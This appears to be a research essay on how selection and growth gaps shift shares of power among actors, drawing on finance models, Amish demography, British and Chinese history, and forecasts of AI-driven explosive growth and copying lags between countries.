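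If one of them instead cares only about how much territory it claims, it spends all 100 units, since it has no other use for them. Its rival does best by spending about 41, which brings it 29% of the territory and leaves it with about 117 units in total. The rival could offer to divide the territory peacefully, but an actor that does not value its savings will not accept less than the 71% it can already get. A deal would save the rival its 41 units but leave the shares unchanged.

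Carlsmith's locusts, named after Shulman's example, are harder still to bargain with because they value growth and consumption for their own sake. They might burn most of a new galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An actor that wanted to use the galaxy for something, even just making paperclips, would see this as a waste and might agree to a slower pace. The locusts wouldn't see less burning as an improvement, and if they value the burning itself, a promise of more territory later may not persuade them to stop either.

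Several of Carlsmith's other examples have already been discussed as sources of a lasting gap. Good actors may have rules against lying or stealing, frail humans to protect, or worries about how their values will change. Other examples are new. Some values may be easier to persuade people of. An actor that doesn't stop to reflect may also grow faster, even if it is making a mistake by its own standards, because it adopts a strategy that causes suffering without asking whether it objects to suffering.

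Caring about a shared resource can also weaken an actor's bargaining position. Suppose two actors claim a region that is worth 100 to whoever owns it, and one of them would still value it at 60 if the other owned it, because it wants the region to survive. If neither backs down, there is a 40% chance that they ruin the region, and otherwise each is equally likely to get it. The actor that cares can expect 48 from the dispute and 60 from giving way, so it gives way. It could copy its rival's threats, but they would not be credible.

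In some of these cases the parties could still reach an agreement. An actor with scruples can offer trade or money to a less scrupulous rival in return for restraint, if the rival wants something besides growth. The only remedy Carlsmith sees against an actor that values growth itself is to stop it from arising or becoming large. He thinks the best futures probably require a lot of this prevention, though he finds the necessary control over others frightening.

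The strategy-stealing assumption probably doesn't hold against every possible set of values, because one can always imagine a rival that enjoys whatever wins. When audience members raised this, Carlsmith agreed that picking the rival in this way was slightly unfair. To be useful, the assumption only has to hold against the rivals that actually arise, and there may never be any pure locusts. A world could tolerate a great variety of values if it excluded only the few that have an advantage.

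This is a good reply to the extreme case, but milder versions of the locust already exist. Christiano himself had noticed that organisations that value expansion for its own sake find it easier to expand than those that see it as a means. Carlsmith expects steady pressure in that direction, as actors come to value the things that help them compete. How much this matters depends on the size of the advantage. If it adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, an actor without it takes about 2,200 years to fall from 50% of the total to 10%, which leaves a long time to notice and respond.

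### Patient fanatics

Even if selection favours patience, patient actors may not want anything good. Christiano guessed that humanity's long-term preferences would be only modestly worse than his own, perhaps ten times worse but probably not a thousand. Crawford points out that religious extremists, ultra-nationalists and ethnic supremacists also care a great deal about the future, and that some might spread faster than altruists.

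Crawford illustrates this with the replicator equation. If 1% of a population consists of altruists who care about the long run, and they spread at a rate of 1.5 while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1, they make up about 60% after ten years. If the population also includes fanatics, who start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8, the altruists' share peaks at just over 20% and then declines. By the formula, the peak comes after a little more than eight years, and the altruists are down to about 1% by year twenty. More ordinary gaps between growth rates would produce the same pattern more slowly.

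Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead for long. In another version of the model, one of ten fanatical groups is spreading faster than the altruists at any moment, while the other nine are spreading more slowly. The altruists still win, because each fanatical group spreads more slowly than they do on average. Crawford worries that fanaticism does best in times of fear and upheaval, when a simple message and a strong group identity attract recruits, and nobody knows how common such times will be.

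Crawford also doubts that patient altruists would beat impatient people. Those who worry most about the far future have the most reason to hesitate before acting drastically, because they know how much could go wrong and are unsure that they have the right values. People with short horizons often change the future without meaning to, for instance by reshaping an institution for their own benefit. This argument applies more to influence in general than to growth, since an altruist who is unsure what to do can still save. Security also removes the fanatics' most obvious advantage, their willingness to use violence, but they can still recruit, so a community that nobody can invade may still lose members who are free to leave.

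### When the practice worth copying is the harmful one

An actor can preserve its share by copying a faster rival, but it may have to adopt the practice it most wanted to avoid. Suppose two communities start at the same size and grow at 3% a year, until one abolishes all free time and begins to grow at 4%. If the other refuses to follow, then after a century it is about 19 times its original size but has only 28% of the total. If it follows, it is about 50 times its original size and still has half the total, but neither community has any free time, and it has lost the way of life for which it wanted influence.

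Shulman's approach would be to copy the practice for now and give it up later. If the second community restores free time after a century, it will have about 2.6 times the output it would have had if it had never copied its rival. Within another 16 years, the extra output makes up for all the output it would have enjoyed in free time during that century. But the rival is still growing one percentage point faster, so the community begins to lose share as soon as it stops copying, unless the competition has ended by then. The people deciding whether to restore free time will also have grown up without it, and may see no reason to want it.

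Assadi treats this second difficulty as one of the main routes to an evolutionary future. Competition may change what actors value, so that even if they can later choose freely, they no longer choose what their predecessors would have chosen. Whether copying destroys something of value also depends on how closely that thing is tied to efficiency. Carlsmith thinks any sufficiently intelligent mind that models itself might be conscious, in which case consciousness would survive even fierce competition. He is less hopeful about pleasure and about kindness to the weak.

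Farming spread partly through this kind of copying. Some hunter-gatherers took up farming when farmers reached them, and accepted the poorer health that came with it. Their descendants could not easily go back, because there were far more of them than hunting and gathering could feed.

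## How fast has selection acted where it has been measured?

Farming spread over thousands of years without anyone keeping accounts. Economists have studied selection closely in financial markets, although mostly in models, because investors keep accounts and compete almost entirely by growing their wealth. Outside finance, the best records are of populations and national economies.

### Investors with wrong beliefs

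In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profits, even if no manager calculated how to do so, because firms that happened to behave that way would prosper and expand while the others shrank. Paul Cootner applied the idea to investors in 1964. Those who forecast best would grow richer, which would give their forecasts more weight in the market and move prices closer to true values. Blume and Easley named this the market selection hypothesis.

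Nobody examined it rigorously for decades. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, then showed that investors with correct beliefs do end up with everything, under certain conditions. All investors must be equally patient. They must be able to bet on every possible outcome, and the economy must not grow without limit. Under the last two conditions, an investor's long-run fate depends on a survival index:

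survival index = ln(patience) − error

Patience here is the factor by which an investor discounts each further year, such as 0.98. In Blume and Easley's simplest example, it is also the fraction of wealth the investor keeps invested each year. The error is the average of ln(true probability/believed probability) over the outcomes that occur, so it is zero for an investor whose beliefs are right. If an investor's index is below the highest, their share of total wealth eventually shrinks toward zero. In the simplest example, the difference between two investors' indexes is the growth gap.

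If investors bet once a year on a fair coin, one who thinks heads has a 60% chance has an error of 0.020 and falls behind an equally patient investor with correct beliefs by about two percentage points a year. If the two start with equal wealth, the mistaken investor is down to 10% of their combined wealth after about 108 years. An investor who thinks the chance is 55% takes about 437 years to fall that far, because halving a small mistake makes selection roughly four times slower. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) similarly concludes that a trader who learns over time, and whose starting beliefs are wrong but close to the truth, may keep a significant share for some time before vanishing.

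Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, asked how long mistaken investors would take to vanish in a more realistic setting. In his model, investors who know the economy's average growth rate trade with investors who are persistently wrong about it, and their trading sets prices. His survival index combines the accuracy of an investor's beliefs with patience and risk aversion, and the investor with the lowest index wins. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones eventually vanish, but Yan calls the process "excessively slow". Easley and Yang report in *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices* that a mistaken investor in Yan's model takes hundreds of years to lose half of an initial wealth share.

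Yan's second finding matters more for secure actors. If preferences differ even slightly, a mistaken investor can take over the whole market. In the coin bet, suppose the investor who believes in 60% heads keeps 98% of wealth invested each year, while the one with correct beliefs keeps 96% invested. The two extra points of saving slightly outweigh the advantage of correct beliefs, so the mistaken investor has the higher index and eventually wins.

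Mistaken beliefs can even help an investor gain wealth relative to others. Blume and Easley give an example in which investors can buy only one asset, so they cannot bet against each other. One investor correctly expects the asset to double in value each period, while another wrongly expects it to triple and therefore saves more. They start with equal wealth, but by the tenth period the accurate investor has less than 3% of their combined wealth.

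### Investors who hate losses

Easley and Yang studied a more familiar weakness, people's tendency to mind losing a dollar more than they enjoy gaining one. Their model has two investors (or two classes of them), a safe bond and a risky stock. The stock's dividend grows by about 6% in a good year and falls by about 2% in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. These values match the average and volatility of consumption growth in twentieth-century data. Both investors have correct beliefs and the same patience (a discount factor of 0.98), but for one of them, a loss on the stock hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Easley and Yang simulated this economy 5,000 times, with each investor starting with half the wealth.

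In the typical run, the loss-averse investor still had 45% of the wealth after 50 years, 41% after 100 and 13% after 1,000. When both investors were more cautious to begin with, the figures were 40%, 29% and under 1%, so even then the loss-averse investor kept more than half of the initial share for a century. Luck could also outweigh the disadvantage of loss aversion for that long, since in one run in twenty of the first version the loss-averse investor had at least 69% of the wealth after 100 years.

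By the odds formula, these results imply a growth gap of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year over the first century. Over the full thousand years, the average gap was about half as large. The gap seems to have narrowed because the loss-averse investor mostly lends, and the other borrows to hold all the stock. While the lender is rich, the borrower borrows a lot and earns a large reward for bearing everyone's risk. As the lender's share shrinks, that reward shrinks, and so does the gap. A handicap may therefore get milder as the actor that has it gets smaller, and assuming a constant growth gap would overstate how fast the last part of its share disappears.

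A difference in patience reverses this result too. If the loss-averse investor's patience is 0.98 and the other's is 0.96, the loss-averse investor eventually owns almost everything. Easley and Yang note that published models have used values from 0.89 to 1.1, so economists disagree about patience by far more than the 0.02 that changes the winner here.

The loss-averse investor's effect on prices can fade sooner than the investor's wealth. Easley and Yang measured this effect by the extra return stocks must offer over bonds. In a version of their model where a loss hurts three times as much as an equal gain pleases, and the loss-averse investor starts with 90% of the wealth, this extra return is at first seven times what it would be without loss aversion. After 50 years, it is typically 3.4 times. Once others have enough money to buy the stock, the loss-averse investor stops holding it and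 then has little effect on its price.

An investor can also keep influencing prices after losing nearly all their wealth. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) describes a pessimist who believes the economy will shrink by about 1% a year when it is growing by 12%. After a century, the rational investor almost certainly owns nearly everything. Yet over a wide range of outcomes the stock's volatility is around 90%, instead of the 18% it would be if either investor were alone in the market. The pessimist has bet their remaining money on disasters, and the price of insurance against a disaster strongly affects the price of everything else. An actor with a tiny share could keep some influence in the same way, by concentrating its resources where others have few.

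### Why some estimates are much faster

*High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces* (Fedyk and Walden, 2007) argues that selection among investors is faster than earlier models suggest. Those models usually contain one risky asset, so an investor makes one mistake at a time, whereas someone who misunderstands the stock market is wrong about hundreds of companies at once. Fedyk and Walden found that in many cases the time it takes to wipe out an irrational investor is inversely proportional to the number of stocks, so if it takes 500 years with one stock, it takes one year with 500. When calibrated to American data, in which stocks partly move together, their model gives about 50 years.

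In the coin example, too, the investor who believes in 60% heads falls to 10% of the total in 11 years with ten independent coins a year, instead of 108 years with one. Trading more often does not by itself have this effect. When Easley and Yang treated each period as a day instead of a year, their results didn't change, because dividing the same risk into smaller pieces adds no new chances to be wrong.

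Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013) calculate a still higher speed in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*. They find that an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of his wealth in about 25 years. If that loss is relative to the wealth of rational investors, his wealth grows about 12 percentage points a year more slowly than theirs.

Records of real investors support something in between. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean followed some 66,000 American households with accounts at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996. Those who traded most earned 11.4% a year while the market returned 17.9%, a gap of nearly six points when continuously compounded. If an overactive trader and an investor earning the market return started with equal wealth, the trader would hold a tenth of the total after about 39 years at those rates. But overactive traders persist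 because new ones keep arriving with money they earned elsewhere, which replaces the wealth that selection removes. A state or an AI-run organisation with a handicap may have no such outside income to restore its share.

### A minority that grows by having children

The Amish are a Christian community in North America that limits its use of modern technology. They make few converts and refuse to fight. They grow because they have large families and most of their children stay. Researchers at Elizabethtown College, who count them every year, put their number at about 178,000 in 2000 and 401,000 in 2024. The Amish population thus grew by 3.4% a year while the United States population grew by about 0.8%, a growth gap of 2.6 percentage points.

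There were only about 6,000 Amish in 1900, so their growth since then has also averaged 3.4% a year. They still make up only slightly more than 0.1% of Americans. If both growth rates continued, the Amish would reach half of the population in about 260 years. The United States would then have about five billion people, which is a good reason to doubt that both rates will continue.

Amish growth depends heavily on how many children couples have and how many of those children stay Amish. Suppose a couple has six children, 85% of them stay, and a generation is 28 years. Each generation is then 2.55 times as large as the last, which is growth of 3.3% a year, close to the actual rate. If only half of the children stayed, growth would fall to 1.4% a year and the Amish would take about a thousand years to become a majority. If 85% stayed but couples had four children, they would take about 600 years.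 With three children per couple and 85% staying, the Amish would barely outgrow their neighbours.

Changes like this have happened elsewhere. French Canadians once had such large families that some nationalists hoped for a "revenge of the cradle" against the English-speaking majority. Women in Quebec were still having about four children each in the late 1950s, but fewer than one and a half by the mid-1980s. The Amish have changed too. Most of them once farmed, but now only a minority do, and a father who works for wages has less use for many children. However, the strictest Amish groups tend to keep more of their children in the community than the most lenient ones. If that continues, the strict groups will make up a growing share of the Amish, and the average child will become less likely to leave.

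A group's share of power can also differ from its share of the population. Amish children leave school at about fourteen, few Amish adults vote, and the community relies on the US government for its defence. That protection has let the Amish, who have no army, multiply more than sixtyfold in 124 years, but it has not given them much say in what the government does.

### Britain and China

Estimates of Britain's rise during the industrial revolution differ widely, mainly because historians measure different things. The economic historian Angus Maddison put the United Kingdom's share of world output at 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.0% in 1870. Paul Bairoch put its share of world manufacturing at 1.9% in 1750 and 22.9% in 1880. Maddison's figures imply that British output grew on average 0.7 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's, and Bairoch's imply a gap of 2.1 points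 for manufacturing.

Both series reflect more than peaceful growth, because Britain was conquering an empire at the time and arranging the empire's trade to suit British manufacturers. Even with that help, Britain's share of the world's manufacturing had fallen to 13.6% by 1913, when the United States made about a third. It would have reached half by the late 1930s if Bairoch's trend had continued. The Americans and the Germans had taken up British methods, and the United States had more people and land than Britain.

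China's rise was faster. Its share of world output, adjusted for price differences between countries, grew from a little over 2% in 1980 to more than 19% in 2024, according to the International Monetary Fund. Over those 44 years, its economy averaged about 5.3 percentage points more growth per year than the rest of the world, although national booms usually fade within a decade or two. If that gap had lasted, China would produce half of the world's output by about 2051. But the gap has narrowed to about two points, and at that rate reaching half would take some seventy years. At market exchange rates, China's share has slipped since 2021.

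China could grow so fast largely because it started far behind and could adopt machines and methods that richer countries had spent two centuries developing. Its growth therefore shows how quickly a willing follower can catch up, but is weak evidence of how quickly a leader can pull away. Britain, which did lead, never had a gap nearly as large across its whole economy.

### When the technology changes first

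Assadi attributes the apparent weakness of competition in the modern world to rapid technological change. Biologists speak of a selective sweep when an advantageous gene spreads until nearly the whole population carries it. Institutions and practices could sweep in the same way, but only if they stay advantageous for long enough. Over the past few centuries, whatever suited one period often did not suit the next, so no practice had time to spread that widely. Some constitutions and religious customs have survived for centuries without being obviously useful in competition.

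Suppose a practice adds one percentage point a year to growth, but after each new wave of technology it is equally likely to add a point or subtract one. The logarithm of the odds then moves up and down at random instead of rising steadily. If a new wave comes every fifty years, moving as far as from a 10% share to a 90% share typically takes about 3,900 years, compared with 439 if the advantage never changes. If a new wave comes every ten years, it takes about 19,000.

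Assadi doesn't think anyone should rely on this. If technological change slows or stops, selection will again have time to act, and whatever practices win then may remain dominant indefinitely. The calm of the past two centuries would then be specific to the transition, and weak evidence about what comes after it.

Even while it lasts, the protection also covers only practices whose value depends on current technology, such as a way of organising factories or armies. Saving more and having more children who stay in the group are advantages at almost any level of technology. The Amish grew at much the same rate before and after the arrival of the car, television and the internet. If secure actors are at a disadvantage mainly because they are impatient or spend on their members, new inventions will not interrupt selection against them.

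### What carries over to economies that double in months

| Case | Growth gap (points a year) | From 10% to 90%, if the gap lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse investor, first century (Easley and Yang) | 0.4 to 0.9 | 480 to 1,150 years |
| Britain, all output, 1700–1870 | 0.7 | 620 years |
| Britain, manufacturing, 1750–1880 | 2.1 | 210 years |
| Amish, 2000–2024 | 2.6 | 170 years |
| China, 1980–2024 | 5.3 | 83 years |
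| Investor who misjudges returns by 20% (Fedyk and colleagues) | 12 | 37 years |

The long times in the last column come from economies that took decades to double. Whether they apply to an economy that doubles in months depends on why each gap exists. The Amish gap depends on how fast people can have and raise children, which faster machines would not change. In the simple models, a difference in patience is a fixed handicap, so selection on patience would also take as long as before. But in an economy that invents and builds a hundred times faster, actors would probably face many more separate decisions they could get wrong each year, and by Fedyk and Walden's reasoning, selection against poor judgement would speed up accordingly.

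How quickly one country can outgrow the others depends on how quickly the others can copy it. China's economy grew by about 8.5% a year after 1980, and its growth rate exceeded the rest of the world's by nearly two-thirds of that figure. If a leader's output doubled every six months and its advantage were the same fraction of its growth rate, its share of world output would rise from 10% to 90% in about five years. But China was catching up with richer countries, and no leader in the table has had a similar advantage. Britain's rivals needed decades to adopt its methods, which was soon enough to limit its lead because British output took more than thirty years to double. If it had doubled every six months, rivals thirty years behind would have been sixty doublings behind.

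The growing party did not exceed a quarter of the total in any of the real cases. These cases are therefore evidence about how large a growth gap can be while the faster party is still fairly small, and about how such gaps close, but they can't show whether others would react differently to a rival approaching half of the total.

Rapid technological change might keep interrupting selection in a much faster economy, but the delay would be shorter. Suppose growth gaps and waves of technology both sped up a hundredfold. Each wave would shift the odds as far as before, and a practice would still need about as many waves to win, but the 3,900 years in the example above would become 39.

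## What would explosive growth do to the time available?

Almost all the growth gaps measured so far come from economies that took decades to double. Explosive growth, meaning growth in world output above 30% a year, would double the world economy in less than three years. If growth also kept accelerating, large economies could grow faster than small ones just because they were larger. Two countries with the same policies and equally patient citizens could then end up with very different shares.

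### Why replacing workers could make growth accelerate

Growth has sped up before. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the growth rate of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Growth whose rate keeps rising is called superexponential.

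The usual explanation starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. A country that doubles its workers and machines can copy every factory and double its output without learning anything new. If it also improves its designs, output more than doubles. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1880 this loop broke in the richest countries, because families became smaller as incomes rose. Since about 1900, output per head in the leading economies has grown by a steady 2% a year.

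Machines that could do any job more cheaply than a person would restore the loop, since an economy can turn its output into more machines. When Davidson added such machines to standard growth models, most of them predicted accelerating growth for plausible values of their parameters. This was true even of models in which new ideas become harder to find, because the number of machines doing research rises fast enough to make up for it. In 2021 he put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30%, and the chance of explosive growth if it arrived at more than a third. Together these gave explosive growth this century a chance of more than 10%. He saw no sign of explosive growth in the economic statistics, and took this as a reason to doubt that it would come within twenty years.

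In their review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek separate the automation of production from the automation of research. Fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. If an automated economy could build a copy of itself in two years, it would grow by 41% a year without any new ideas. That growth rate would be explosive but constant. Automating research could make the rate rise by shortening the two years, but it might not transform the economy if production still depended on human labor.

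AI progress could also speed itself up before the rest of the economy changes. AI systems could write better AI software, design better chips or help to produce more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each of these feedback loops would sustain acceleration on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production.

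### Bottlenecks and harder ideas

A restaurant with one cook and infinitely fast waiters serves no more dinners than the cook can prepare. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the whole economy in this way. Every task is essential, and the tasks that people still do slowly are "weak links" that hold back everything else. Suppose machines take over tasks that account for a fraction s of all costs, and do them infinitely well. Output then rises by a factor of

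(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and in this model it is below 1. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. If machines did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by 50% at the same σ, or by about 19% with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer. With σ at 0.3, even perfect automation of 95% of tasks would make output only 3.6 times as large. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5%.

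Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. They estimated how many tasks machines had taken over in the past by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come even sooner than in their fast case, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

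In the slower simulation, growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, but ends up very low if 3% of tasks always need people. The two paths look the same for 75 years, so a country hoping to react in time could not tell from growth statistics alone which one it was on.

Diminishing returns may also make runaway self-improvement less likely. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that each further unit of AI progress has required more research money than the one before. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

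*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops that could outweigh diminishing returns to research. Better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to unlimited growth within six years.

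This result holds despite bottlenecks if machines take over further tasks fast enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth accelerates once machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold back the rest, but expects this to take a long time. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that most of the disagreement between the two groups is about how seriously to take such bottlenecks. The theory therefore leaves open how soon machines will do the last of these tasks, including the physical ones.

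### Where things stand in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, and output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is fast for a rich country but far below 30%.

The signs of acceleration come from inside AI companies. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded in November that AI development there was already, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. An Anthropic founder agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

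Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that 2027 will probably bring AI systems so good at research that a company would rather have them alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. This forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given the speed-up they now infer from METR's report less than a 4% chance.

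Ege Erdil, a researcher who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, expects a longer wait. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He has also shortened his forecast. In an earlier interview with Patel, he expected AGI to take another three decades, and *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date at the time for US growth above 5% as 2055 to 2060.

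Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies.

Most of these dates are for advances in AI, not for growth in output. By the weak-links formula, if σ is 0.5 or lower, automating all white-collar work in 2028 would raise output by at most 50% until machines could also do physical work. But Forethought estimates that soon after AGI arrives, physical capital such as factories and robots could double in about a year. If so, explosive growth could soon follow.

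### How a small lead becomes a large one

Davidson also wrote the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He starts with countries that neither trade with nor copy one another, and assumes that each grows at a rate proportional to its own size. Output then follows the equation

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is the country's starting size and k sets the pace. Take k = 0.05. A country of size 1 begins by growing at 5% a year and doubles in ten years. The second doubling takes five years and the third two and a half, so an endless series of doublings would fit into twenty years. A real economy would run into some limit first.

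Now add a second country that starts at 0.9.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate (continuous) | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 5% | 53% |
| 10 | 2 | 1.6 | 10% | 55% |
| 19 | 20 | 6.2 | 100% | 76% |
| 19.8 | 100 | 8.3 | 500% | 92% |

The follower's only handicap is a late start. It reaches size 1 after 2.2 years, and from then on it repeats whatever the leader did 2.2 years earlier. The delay stays the same length, but the leader grows by more and more during it. Growth over the previous 2.2 years accounts for about a tenth of the leader's output at the start and more than nine-tenths by year 19.8.

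Most of the shift in share therefore comes very late. The leader takes more than fifteen years to go from 53% to 60%, but less than ten months to go from 76% to 92%. Halfway through, the follower has lost only about two percentage points. If growth rates were constant, a follower growing 10% more slowly than the leader would lose this much share only after the leader's economy had doubled more than thirty times. Here it takes fewer than seven doublings, because the follower grows 10% more slowly than the leader at first but 92% more slowly by year 19.8.

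The follower also catches up if growth stops. Suppose neither country can grow beyond size 100. The leader reaches that size in year 19.8, and the follower catches up 2.2 years later. By then, the leader will have held more than 80% of their combined output for about two years. Forethought accepts that this kind of lead is temporary unless the leader uses it to claim something lasting, such as the resources of the solar system.

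### What a delay is worth

A follower can also be late because it copies the leader instead of inventing things itself. If it does everything the leader does L years later, and both grow at a continuous rate g, it trails by a factor of

e^(gL)

L is the copying lag. The blog ChatGDP compares the effect to a bicycle race. When riders reach a downhill stretch, the distance between them grows, although they stay the same number of seconds apart.

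| Growth | Leader's size relative to a follower two years behind | Leader's share of the two | Lag that would leave the follower with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.06 times | 51.5% | 74 years |
| 30% a year | 1.7 times | 63% | 8.4 years |
| One doubling a year | 4 times | 80% | 3.2 years |
| One doubling a month | 17 million times | nearly 100% | 3.2 months |

However long a doubling takes, the last column equals about 3.2 doublings, which is the furthest a follower can fall behind the leader and still keep a tenth of the total.

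Today's lags between economies look harmless only because growth is slow. In one of Forethought's examples, the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If both economies later double every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, its economy will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large as the follower's.

A copying lag does less lasting damage than a permanent gap in growth rates, which keeps widening the ratio between the two countries. With a lag, the ratio stays constant while growth is steady, even if it is fast, and shrinks if growth slows. The follower's loss depends on how fast the leader is growing at the time, so a short period of extreme growth can hurt it more than a century of ordinary growth.

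ChatGDP applies this to poor countries. In its central scenario, the richest economies take 15 years to automate fully and eventually grow at 18% a year, while poor countries follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the poor countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. The formula gives nearly the same answer, since ten years of 18% growth multiplies an economy by 5.2.

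Such a lag could exist even if everyone could download the same AI. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money where it replaces a worker paid $65,000, but not where it replaces one paid $2,000. In ChatGDP's model, the lag depends on how quickly machines get cheaper. If the ratio of machine costs to wages is ten times higher in a poor country than in a rich one, and machine costs halve every three years, the poor country automates ten years later.

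The economists Comin and Mestieri measured the spread of 25 technologies across 139 countries. They found that newer technologies reached poor countries much sooner than older ones had, but that the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. Poor countries got the internet roughly six years after rich ones. If a leader and a follower both doubled in size every year, a six-year lag would leave the follower at 1/64 of the leader's size. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, objected that many poor countries never finished adopting earlier technologies, so their delay was not a fixed number of years. A few poor countries did catch up through low-wage work, and if AI takes over that work, catching up may become even harder.

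### Trade, and what no country makes alone

The model of two isolated countries leaves out trade. If countries trade freely, their economies grow together, and the bloc with the largest combined output grows fastest. Forethought therefore puts the threshold for outgrowing the rest of the world at half of world output, while the United States produces only about a quarter.

Forethought thinks the United States could get there by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. American output is now about a third of everyone else's, and if that ratio rose eightfold, the United States would have about 72% of the total. The same rise would take China to two-thirds. But Britain only went from 1% to 8%, so its rise shows little about whether a country that starts with a quarter of the world economy can take most of the rest.

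An alliance would start closer to a dominant share of world output than a single country would. By Forethought's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over 50%. In the model, a bloc with that share can become dominant, but only if growth becomes extremely fast. Suppose a bloc with 51% of output faces a rival with 49%, and the larger bloc would reach infinite output in twenty years if nothing stopped it. The smaller bloc is then about ten months behind. The larger bloc reaches a 90% share only when its output is doubling every 26 days.

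A bloc that cuts itself off also loses access to what others make. Advanced chips need parts and machines from many countries. The United States, for example, would have to reinvent the chip-printing machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Forethought considers a case in which a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third, leaving their shares of the total unchanged. An economy that doubles every year would regain its old size in 19 months, and one that doubles every week would do so in 11 days. Forethought therefore thinks a leader might accept the loss, withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawing to get terms that keep it ahead.

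This reply assumes that both sides lose the same fraction of their output. Suppose the United States has 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of it in the break, while the rest of the world loses half of its 40%. Each side is left with a fifth of the original total, so the United States no longer has a majority. Countries that make something the leader can't replace quickly would therefore have some power to prevent a break.

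### Copying, and the precedent

According to Forethought, the most serious objection is technological copying, which helped China catch up. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an earlier model, included a graph that made it much easier to build similar systems. A competitor can also rent an AI system and train another on its output, or buy a robot and take it apart to copy it.

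The leader's own companies would do much to spread growth to other countries. Superhuman AI is worth most when it can direct factories, workers and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. An American system might show German workers how to build better robots with German machines, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German owners might keep most of the profit, but a single AI company could take most of it.

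To prevent this, a government would have to ban sales that make both sides richer. Each sale also helps the rest of the world learn how to make the product, and neither the seller nor the buyer has a reason to care about that. A country that wanted the largest possible share would therefore have to accept lower income for a time. Forethought doubts that the United States, with its competing companies and liberal values, would do this to other democracies. It is more likely if a small group has seized power, or if a group of allies wants to shut out authoritarian rivals. Allies have already begun to do this to some extent, with export controls on AI chips.

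Secrecy could slow copying even without a ban. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use. A company that did so would give up sales but keep its lead for longer.

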